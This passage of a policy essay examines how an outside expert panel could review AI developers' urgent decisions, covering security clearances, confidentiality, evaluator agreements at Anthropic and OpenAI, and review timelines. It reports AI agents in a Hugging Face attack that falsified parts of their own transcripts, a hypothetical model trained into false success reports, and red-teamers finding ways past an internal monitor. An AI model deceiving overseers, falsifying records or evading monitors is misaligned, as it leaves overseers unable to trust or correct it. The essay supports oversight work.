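In a seven-minute meeting on January 31, 1950, three senior officials, including the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, recommended that Truman proceed. By one account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when everyone nodded, he said the United States had no choice. He announced the decision that day. His letter to Lilienthal, summarised in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), also restricted further official information.

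The essay in The New York Review of Books argues that Truman chose correctly between his options, but that nobody had developed the Fermi–Rabi proposal into one of them. There is no record that anyone asked either man to explain it further. In a public debate, someone might have worked out a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which other countries could have monitored from a distance. The Soviet government might well have refused, since there is no sign that it hesitated over its own programme. But because of the secrecy, very few people had a chance to improve a proposal that two members had written in a weekend.

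### The removal of Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but kept his clearance as a consultant to the Commission. The Commission, by then chaired by Strauss, suspended that clearance at the end of 1953. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's earlier ties to Communists, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

At a hearing that began in April 1954, the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, used the majority annex against Oppenheimer, one of the six men who had signed it. Oppenheimer testified that the committee had told the commissioners its opposition was not unqualified and permanent. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, which printed parts of the transcript, Robb then quoted the annex's statement that a super bomb should never be produced. Oppenheimer had to agree that the annex contained that statement.

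The hearing board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, and in June the commissioners agreed by four to one. They acted a day before his consulting contract was due to expire, so they could have ended his access by waiting. The Commission's majority said that its decision rested on his character and associations, not on his advice about the bomb. There were grounds for concern, since he had admitted lying to security officers during the war. But the hearing had treated his confidential advice as possible evidence of disloyalty, and other advisers could see that theirs might be treated the same way. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been flawed.

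His clearance had let him see the evidence he needed to give useful advice, but it later gave the Commission a way to shut him out. JASON recovered more easily after losing a contract in 2019, because another agency could offer it a new one. A person whom the government has declared a security risk can't simply find another sponsor. Advisers who need their clearances for other work may also soften their advice to avoid losing them, though nobody can measure how often this happens.

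### When an AI review would involve state secrets

Many urgent decisions about AI models would not involve state secrets. In the hypothetical case of the half-trained model, the suspicious test results and the training method belong to the company, and a confidentiality agreement would cover them.

Biological evidence is more likely to be classified. To judge whether a model's instructions would help someone make a weapon, an expert might have to compare them with what a government knows about past weapons programmes. Cyber evidence raises a similar problem if a model finds a flaw in military equipment, or one that an intelligence agency already knows about and uses. A government might also test a model with classified methods and tell the developer only the result. The developer would then not know how strong the evidence was when deciding whether to release the model.

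Governments may also start restricting material that experts can now read freely. In July 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of unclassified weapons test reports from its public website. It argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed descriptions of weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Officials could make the same argument about a large collection of results showing where AI safeguards fail. A panel whose members have no clearances might then lose access to evidence it had been using.

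### Whom a clearance rule would exclude

A developer could avoid these problems by requiring every member to hold a clearance, but would then lose many good candidates. The US government grants full clearances only to citizens, with narrow exceptions for limited access. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known researchers in AI, is British and Canadian, so he could not get a full clearance. Citizens with close family in China may face long investigations. Others will refuse to apply because clearance holders accept lifelong duties of secrecy and may have to let the government check their writing before they publish it.

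The remaining candidates would be more American and more likely to have worked for the government or its contractors. They might be excellent individually but share the same blind spots. Fermi and Rabi, who found the middle course in 1949, were immigrants. They were citizens by then, so the rule would not have excluded them, but it would exclude a similar immigrant who was not yet a citizen.

It therefore makes sense to require clearances for only some seats. On a panel of six, the computer security specialist and at least one expert on model behaviour should have them, along with the alternates for biological weapons. One cleared member would not be enough, because she could not discuss what she had read with the others, and they could not tell whether she had misunderstood it.

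### What members without clearances could do

Members without clearances could often reason from a summary. Suppose a classified test finds that a model gives substantial help with one difficult step in making a toxin. The cleared members could ask the agency for permission to tell their colleagues that much, without naming the toxin or the step. The others could then ask how often the model's safeguards block such requests, whether repeated attempts could get around them, and what the company would lose by waiting a month. The 1949 committee made a similar distinction when it proposed to tell the public about deuterium but not about ignition.

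To check whether a classified result matters to the decision, the company could write down what it would do if the result were alarming and what it would do if it were reassuring. If the company would delay the release either way because its ordinary safeguards had failed, the panel could advise it without seeing the result.

Some of the necessary expertise is also available outside classified work. In April 2026, more than 100 people from universities, national laboratories, governments and AI companies met in California to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Restocking the Pentagon* (2026). A meeting that broad presumably relied on unclassified material.

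Still, only the cleared members would have a chance of noticing a mistake in the classified test, such as a poor method. The panel's advice should therefore identify any conclusion that depends on evidence only some members saw.

The company can also limit a sponsor's power over the panel. It should not sponsor the clearances itself, even if it is an approved contractor, because it could then cut off a critic by ending the sponsorship. A research centre that works for several agencies would be a better sponsor, although the government would still decide whether to clear each person. A member who loses her clearance should keep her seat. A cleared alternate would take over the work that involves classified evidence, and she would continue to advise on everything else.

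## Company secrets and the right to publish

Panel members' access to a developer's own secrets would depend on a contract instead of a security clearance, and the same contract would control what they could say afterwards. A company will show more to people who can't repeat it, but the public then learns less from them. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated contracts of this kind with outside evaluators, and the terms they agreed on are the best available guide to what a panel could ask for.

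### What a developer has reason to protect

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. Rivals would also like to know the model's architecture (the design of its neural network) and how the company trained it. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets.

Customers' conversations with a model contain their private business, which the company has usually promised to protect. Legal advice is also sensitive. American courts generally let a company keep its lawyers' advice from its opponents, but the company can lose that protection by showing the advice to outsiders. OpenAI has good reason to worry about this. California sued the company in the week it announced its embedded assessors, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according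 to ITPro.

A developer also has to hide the weaknesses in its own defences. In October 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models internally and found several new ways past it, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic in March. A list of ways to evade a monitor is about the best evidence of whether the monitor works, but it is also a set of instructions that a future model could learn if the list ended up in its training data.

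Training methods present the same difficulty. Suppose the automatic grader had rewarded the half-trained model whenever it reported success, without checking whether the report was true. The model would then have learned to give false reports. The quickest way to find this out is to read the grader's code and the training records, which would also be useful to a rival.

Even the architecture can matter, because a reviewer who knows nothing about it may not realise how much of a model's reasoning the monitors miss. Most current models write out at least some of their reasoning in words, which monitors read. A model designed to reason in long strings of numbers would leave them much less to read. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had called a proposal to avoid such designs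 one of the most useful things the industry could do.

### What reviewers could publish before the autumn of 2026

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's first work with AI companies as a series of informal pilots and called for formal arrangements with commitments on access. As late as June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR disclosed this at the top of the summary, so readers could allow for it, but they couldn't tell what, if anything, OpenAI had changed.

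METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the company's written assessments of the dangers its models pose, relied on both public and private evidence. METR (2025) noted that the public version of the pilot report contained much of the evidence Anthropic cited. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered a later report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where private evidence had influenced its conclusions. A panel could do the same with almost no extra work.

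The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a harder test, because the findings were embarrassing. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report by METR and Redwood Research. The two groups also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But Reuters reported that they also admitted fearing that a harsh experience would deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this fear affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

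A company can influence what outsiders write even without a veto, because outsiders who hope to be invited back may soften their reports. Members of a standing panel would have less reason to do this if the company couldn't easily remove them, since their access wouldn't depend on its goodwill after each review.

### The October dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence".

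But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One proposal for preventing leaks was to have employees watch the evaluators work, which would presumably have made other employees less willing to speak frankly to the evaluators. One of the sources said Anthropic's position had softened in some of the talks by October 8.

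Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms until the two sides had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

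These replies are consistent with the sources' account. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what counts as confidential, such a clause can work much like a right to approve the text.

METR proposed its own terms on October 14. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

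### The dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three employees in a dispute over what they had told outsiders. On October 1, it confirmed to AFP that three people had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

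Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

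Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers said in their open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Jasmine Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

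OpenAI answered the letter on October 9 in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found clear violations and a breach of trust beyond anything the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It agreed with the letter about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring and said it was still committed to embedded assessors. It declined to describe the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private.

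Nobody outside can tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't properly publish, and the three may not know which of their actions it objected to. But employees who don't know what the offence was can't be sure how to avoid it, so the cautious ones will tell outsiders less. A panel depends on those people for candid answers. A developer that sets up a panel should give its staff a written list of what they may tell members without asking permission. The list would protect an employee in Korbak's position and make a real breach easier to prove.

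### METR's terms at Anthropic

Under the agreement announced on October 15, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

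Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR. It withholds the architecture because METR's people may also work with other developers, but Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question requires them.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as examples. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

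In return, METR's team accepts binding confidentiality agreements and works separately from the rest of the organisation. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. METR already had some practice at keeping secrets. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and that everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

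Anthropic doesn't offer these terms to everyone. It is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic grants | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first. Anthropic says newer partners must first show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. That is reasonable, but it means a new evaluator has to satisfy the company before it can criticise the company freely.

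Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel isn't exact. One important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic entered this agreement voluntarily. The terms look generous, but most of the public description of them comes from Anthropic. A report that Anthropic badly wanted to change would test them, and no such dispute appears to have become public yet.

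### The four agreements at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it computes its answers. thezvi quotes the main terms from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements:

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What it can publish |
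|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | None reported | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
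| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | None reported | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.)

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It can question versions of the model saved at different stages and read records of what the model did. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope.

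Apollo's task is the closest to what a panel would have to judge. It will assess the claims that training didn't reward subversion, that determined testing doesn't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will give Apollo training data, monitoring records and unreleased models. However, OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak with, according to Mother Jones. In many cases, OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams.

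If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said the assessors can ask to interview people who aren't on the list. An employee whose concern management doesn't share would still have to raise it in management's presence, or at least with its knowledge.

OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI's standard is looser than Anthropic's list of fixed categories. Almost anything inside an AI company is confidential in some sense, so how much OpenAI can redact depends largely on how it uses the word.

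The agreement also has an attestation rule. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule has a sensible basis, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a published report will make the claim look like fact. But suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if the logs show it, but if there are no logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. That request may reveal the engineer as the source, particularly if only a few people knew, and OpenAI dismissed Korbak, by his account, over how he talked to METR. If OpenAI refuses, the public learns only that it declined to confirm something.

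### Whether this is employee-like access

On September 12, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers said that the November terms fell well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

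Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Balesni said that in his last week at the company, he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why anyone was still negotiating after Altman's public commitment.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

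Both descriptions can be accurate, because the access is deep on a few subjects but doesn't resemble an employee's. METR's team at Anthropic, with its desks and ordinary conversations with colleagues, has access much closer to an employee's. The narrower access may be enough for the questions OpenAI set, but it is a poor way to find problems that nobody thought to include in the scope. A failure like the unmonitored evaluations before the Hugging Face attack could easily fall outside that scope.

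A panel with seven days wouldn't have time to read thousands of Slack messages, so it wouldn't need everything the critics want for embedded evaluators. It would still need private interviews, because asking an engineer what worries her may be the fastest way to find out what the documents leave out.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

An earlier group of outside reviewers at an AI company had much more freedom to speak. In 2016 DeepMind, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was building Streams, an app to warn hospital staff about acute kidney injury. Its partner, the Royal Free hospital trust in London, had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients. That July, DeepMind appointed nine unpaid public figures to review its health work. They had a budget to commission their own investigations and published a report each year. They appear not to have signed non-disclosure agreements.

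The first report, in July 2017, found that the original agreement with the hospital lacked clarity. It came out within days of a ruling by Britain's data protection regulator that the hospital had failed to comply with the law when it shared the records. The second report, in 2018, warned that DeepMind could gain excessive monopoly power over health services and recommended that the company clarify its business model.

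These reviewers could speak freely partly because they needed little secret information. They could judge a contract or a privacy policy without seeing patients' records or the code of a frontier model. If an AI developer's panel insisted on the same freedom, the company would probably show it little more than it shows the public.

The freedom to publish didn't keep the panel going either. In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the review panel ended. The public can still read the panel's criticisms, which wouldn't be possible if it had advised only in private.

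### A graded scheme for a panel

A developer could sort its secrets by how much a panel needs them and how much harm a leak would do. The scheme below assumes six members, three of whom can read technical evidence about models.

| Who sees it | What it includes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All members | Records of the suspicious tests or incident, the staff's competing explanations, the draft risk report or safety case, and a list of what the company has withheld | On laptops the company supplies; no copies |
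| Two or three technical members, on site | Training data, grading code, known ways past the monitors, and any part of the architecture that affects what monitors can read | At the company's offices; members leave their notes there |
| Nobody on the panel; the company attests to the facts | The content of customers' conversations, and details of architecture and computing power that don't affect the decision | A named executive signs a written answer to the panel's exact question |

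Using company laptops is a nuisance for panel members, but outside groups are targets for theft. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers in 2026 stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and they later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A panel of half a dozen professors using their own computers would be easier to attack than METR.

The on-site members should be able to see more of the architecture than METR normally sees at Anthropic. Anthropic's stated worry was that evaluators may also work with other companies, and barring panel members from working for rivals largely addresses that. At least two members should always examine the architecture together, so that each can catch the other's mistakes. They could then tell the rest of the panel what they concluded and how sure they are, without describing the method.

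Attestation is the weakest kind of evidence because the panel has to trust the company. It works best for narrow questions of fact, such as "Did any customer's conversation show the same behaviour in the past 30 days, and how did you search?" If an embedded evaluator already has access to the records, the panel could ask them to check the answer. The panel should also record who signed the attestation, since an executive is likely to check a statement more carefully if she has to sign it.

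The panel needs the facts the lawyers were advising on, but not their advice. The contract should therefore say that sending a copy of an incident log to a lawyer doesn't by itself make the log privileged.

Members could interview any employee in private, and employees could contact them directly. Members wouldn't attribute a statement to anyone without permission. If the panel couldn't confirm an important claim from the records, it could still use the claim in its private advice and label it as unconfirmed. OpenAI's attestation rule is easier to defend for a public report than for a confidential warning to the people making the decision.

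What members can say in public would depend on the date:

- **During the review**, they say nothing about its content. The company doesn't claim the panel's support either, unless the panel has agreed to the wording.
- **Within 30 days of giving its advice**, the panel publishes a short notice with the question, its answer, what it asked for and didn't get, and which conclusions rest on attestation. The company has the first ten of those days to request redactions, in categories that the contract lists.
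- **If the panel thinks a redaction misleads readers**, it says so in the notice, without revealing the content.
- **Once the company has fixed a security weakness, or after 90 days**, the panel may describe it in general terms. The panel can extend this deadline if the description would still help an attacker.

Software security researchers often give a manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Some flaws in AI models will take longer to repair, so the panel needs the power to extend the deadline.

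The contract should make one exception to members' silence during a review. If members believe that people outside the company are in immediate danger and that management won't act, they may tell the board and the responsible public authority at once. Without that clause, a member who learned in the summer of 2026 that agents were breaking into Hugging Face might have had to choose between warning the company and keeping her promise of silence.

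The scheme also has to cover models that the company hasn't released. If the panel accepted Transluce's restriction, it could publish nothing about the half-trained model, and so nothing about the kind of decision for which it exists. The notice doesn't have to name the model or reveal how it works. For the invented case, it could read:

> The company asked whether to continue training a model that had given false accounts of its actions in several tests. We advised it to pause for two weeks and repeat the tests with corrected instructions. Three of us examined the training records at the company's offices, and our advice depends partly on what they found. The company answered one question about customer use in a signed statement that we could not check. It asked us to remove one paragraph about the training method. We agreed, and the removal does not change our conclusions.

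A rival would learn very little from that notice. But an employee who knew the model had also given false accounts outside the tests could tell from it that the panel hadn't heard about them, and could write to the panel's secretary.

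## Reviewing evidence in days

A panel with the right to see a developer's records still has to read them before the decision is due, and the sample remit gives it seven days. Outside reviews of AI companies have usually taken four weeks or more. Reviewers spent some of that time reading and thinking, which a panel can't skip. They spent the rest waiting for data, agreeing on redactions and preparing text for the public, and a panel that advises in private can avoid much of this.

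### Where the weeks went

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first, a trial run in 2025, Anthropic argued that two of its models were very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through "sabotage", meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) 69 days after receiving the draft. Its latest reviews separately cover two sections of a 186-page report, which Anthropic published on August 14, 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

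| Subject of the review | Start | Publication | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | August 20, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 69 |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | February 11, 2026 | March 12, 2026 | 29 |
| Hugging Face attack | July 29, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 28 |
| August risk report, section on misalignment | August 14, 2026 | October 20, 2026 | 67 |
| August risk report, section on automated research | August 14, 2026 | November 5, 2026 | 83 |

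(The last two rows count from the day Anthropic published the report. METR may have started earlier or later.)

The August reviews show how quickly evidence goes out of date. The August report described Anthropic's models as of July 15, and by the time the first review appeared, METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The time the reviews took doesn't prove that METR is slow, because nobody needed them for an urgent decision.

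The Opus 4.6 review is more useful as a guide, because METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* gives the dates of each step:

| Step | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| METR reads the draft, asks questions and writes a first review | February 11 to 25 | 14 |
| Anthropic revises its report | February 25 to March 3 | 6 |
| METR updates its review | March 3 to 4 | 1 |
| Anthropic checks the review before publication | March 4 to 12 | 8 |

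A panel advising management could skip the last eight days and probably most of the six before that. It would still need something like METR's first 14 days, which is twice what the remit allows. METR also had a head start because it had reviewed the pilot report and measured the abilities of earlier Claude models. It could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel, and Anthropic had written out its whole argument before METR began, so METR only had to look for the weak points.

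METR also had evidence that a panel consulted before a release would lack. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Another Anthropic report from February concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release. An honest panel in a critical window would therefore have to say "we can't tell" more often than METR did.

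Some of METR's most useful contributions came from asking how Anthropic had arrived at an answer. During the pilot, Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 staff surveyed thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally said that it likely could or already did, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. A panel could ask about both findings on its first day, but it might not get answers by the seventh.

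A panel that waited for the evidence to settle might never give advice, because more time doesn't always bring more certainty. METR spent from August 12 to October 29 studying whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, with what it called unprecedented access to internal data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had started the process earlier in the year, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Yet Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its view of what might slow further progress several times during the work and ended with no confidence in its conclusion on that point.

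### Six days with the Hugging Face records

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what reviewers can learn and get wrong in two days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope.

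OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but there were three visits in the end. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes them in an appendix. The transcripts in the table record what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

| Visit | Transcripts | State of the investigation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80 at first, then about 280 | No confident conclusions |
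| August 5 to 6 | About 285 | Better understanding, but the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity |
| August 15 to 16 | About 1,300 | Over 90% of the activity covered |

The investigators had a partial draft after two days, at the end of their first visit. But OpenAI had selected the first transcripts, and the full record of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a large project, was the name of an agent.

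They spent six of the 28 days on site. Much of the rest went on requests for data, redrafting and OpenAI's comments. For example, OpenAI took five days to reply to their second report, which they submitted on August 7. On August 3 they had asked for a broader set of records, but OpenAI said compiling them would take substantial extra time, and they agreed to carry on with less. They received most of what they wanted 12 days later. If the two sides had agreed beforehand on which records OpenAI would hand over after an incident, they might have been able to do the work of the third visit on the first.

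Even then, three people couldn't have read everything. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute about 50 hours. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators then had trouble reading.

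The investigators reported that the agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Mother Jones quoted Greenblatt as writing that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that no one could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

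A panel will face the same choice on a smaller scale. It could reduce the danger by using a model unrelated to the one under review, perhaps one with freely available weights that runs on the company's own machines, so that confidential information stays inside the company. METR had earlier advised Anthropic to use several different models for important checks, in case one missed something or colluded with another. Panel members should also read a random sample of records themselves. If the AI's summaries of those records are wrong, the members will know not to rely on its other summaries.

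There is a case for keeping the first investigation small. On July 28, METR described what a thorough one would need, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data. The Decoder's summary of the proposal says a narrower investigation could provide basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues established a good deal about what had happened even though they couldn't run the main model from the attack, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too. The basic facts may be enough to decide whether to restart a test.

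### Two fast public reviews

In December 2020, an FDA advisory committee reviewed the first two Covid-19 vaccines in the United States within a week of each other.

| Step in 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Company applies for emergency authorization | November 20 | November 30 |
| FDA publishes briefing papers | December 8 | December 15 |
| Committee meets and votes | December 10: 17 to 4 in favour, one abstention | December 17: 20 to 0 in favour, one abstention |
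| FDA authorizes the vaccine | December 11 | December 18 |
| Total | 21 days | 18 days |

The committee's part in each review, from the briefing papers to the vote, took two days. It could work that fast because others had already done much of the work. The FDA had announced in June that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, and in October that it wanted a median of two months' follow-up after vaccination. The committee had discussed the standards on October 22, before any company had applied. The FDA's staff then spent nearly three weeks reviewing Pfizer's data and gave the members their findings.

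The evidence was also unusually clear. In the main analysis of Pfizer's trial, 162 people given a placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with eight given the vaccine. Pfizer had designed the trial to answer the question the FDA would ask. Researchers who find that a model has given a few false reports partway through training have no comparable trial.

Even so, the hurry affected the first vote. The FDA asked about everyone aged 16 and over, and some members who voted no objected mainly to how little data there was on 16- and 17-year-olds. A panel with a week to work should consider on the first day whether to split the company's question in two.

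An AI developer's panel would have no equivalent of the FDA's staff, who are experts and don't work for the manufacturer. The closest substitutes are embedded evaluators, if the company has any, and a small staff of the panel's own. Without them, the panel's members must do in one week the work that the FDA's reviewers did in the three weeks before the committee met.

Meta set up the Oversight Board as an outside body to rule on disputed decisions about users' posts on Facebook and Instagram. An ordinary case can take 90 days. In 2023 the board introduced an expedited procedure with a limit of 30 days, and said it might decide some cases within 48 hours. It announced its first two expedited cases, which concerned videos from the war between Israel and Hamas, on December 7, 2023 and published its decisions on December 19.

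The board saved time by having five members decide each case without a vote of the full board, and by not considering public comments. It had agreed on this shorter procedure in advance, so nobody had to argue about its fairness during the review. But the 12 days don't include the weeks between Meta's removal of the videos and the board's announcement. Meta had also restored both videos by then, which made the decisions less urgent. And five people can rewatch a short video as often as they like, but a panel can't read a million tokens in full.

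### Trial monitoring boards

The closest model for a fast AI panel may be the data and safety monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians who monitor a medical trial while it runs. In many trials, the board sees the results as they build up but the company that makes the drug doesn't, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. A statistician outside the company prepares confidential reports for the board, which usually says after each meeting only whether the trial should continue, change or stop.

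So when something alarming happens, the board already knows most of what it needs. It has also agreed in advance how strong the evidence must be before it recommends stopping early. It needs this rule because the more often it looks at the data, the more likely it is to see a misleading result by chance.

Suppose a trial gives a drug to half its patients and a placebo to the other half, and will end after 200 deaths. The board looks at the results after every 50. If the drug has no effect, each death is equally likely to occur in either group. Statisticians can measure how surprising the split is with

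z = (placebo deaths − drug deaths) ÷ √(all deaths).

If they looked only once, at the end, they would normally accept that the drug makes a difference if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone produces such a result only 5% of the time. If they applied that limit at all four looks, a useless drug would cross it at some point about 13% of the time. A widely used rule by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming brings the overall risk back to 5% by setting much higher limits at the early looks. With four looks, the limit at look k is 2.024 × √(4/k).

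| Look | Deaths so far | z needed | Smallest split that crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4.05 | 40 to 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.86 | 65 to 35 |
| 3 | 150 | 2.34 | 90 to 60 |
| 4 | 200 | 2.02 | 115 to 85 |

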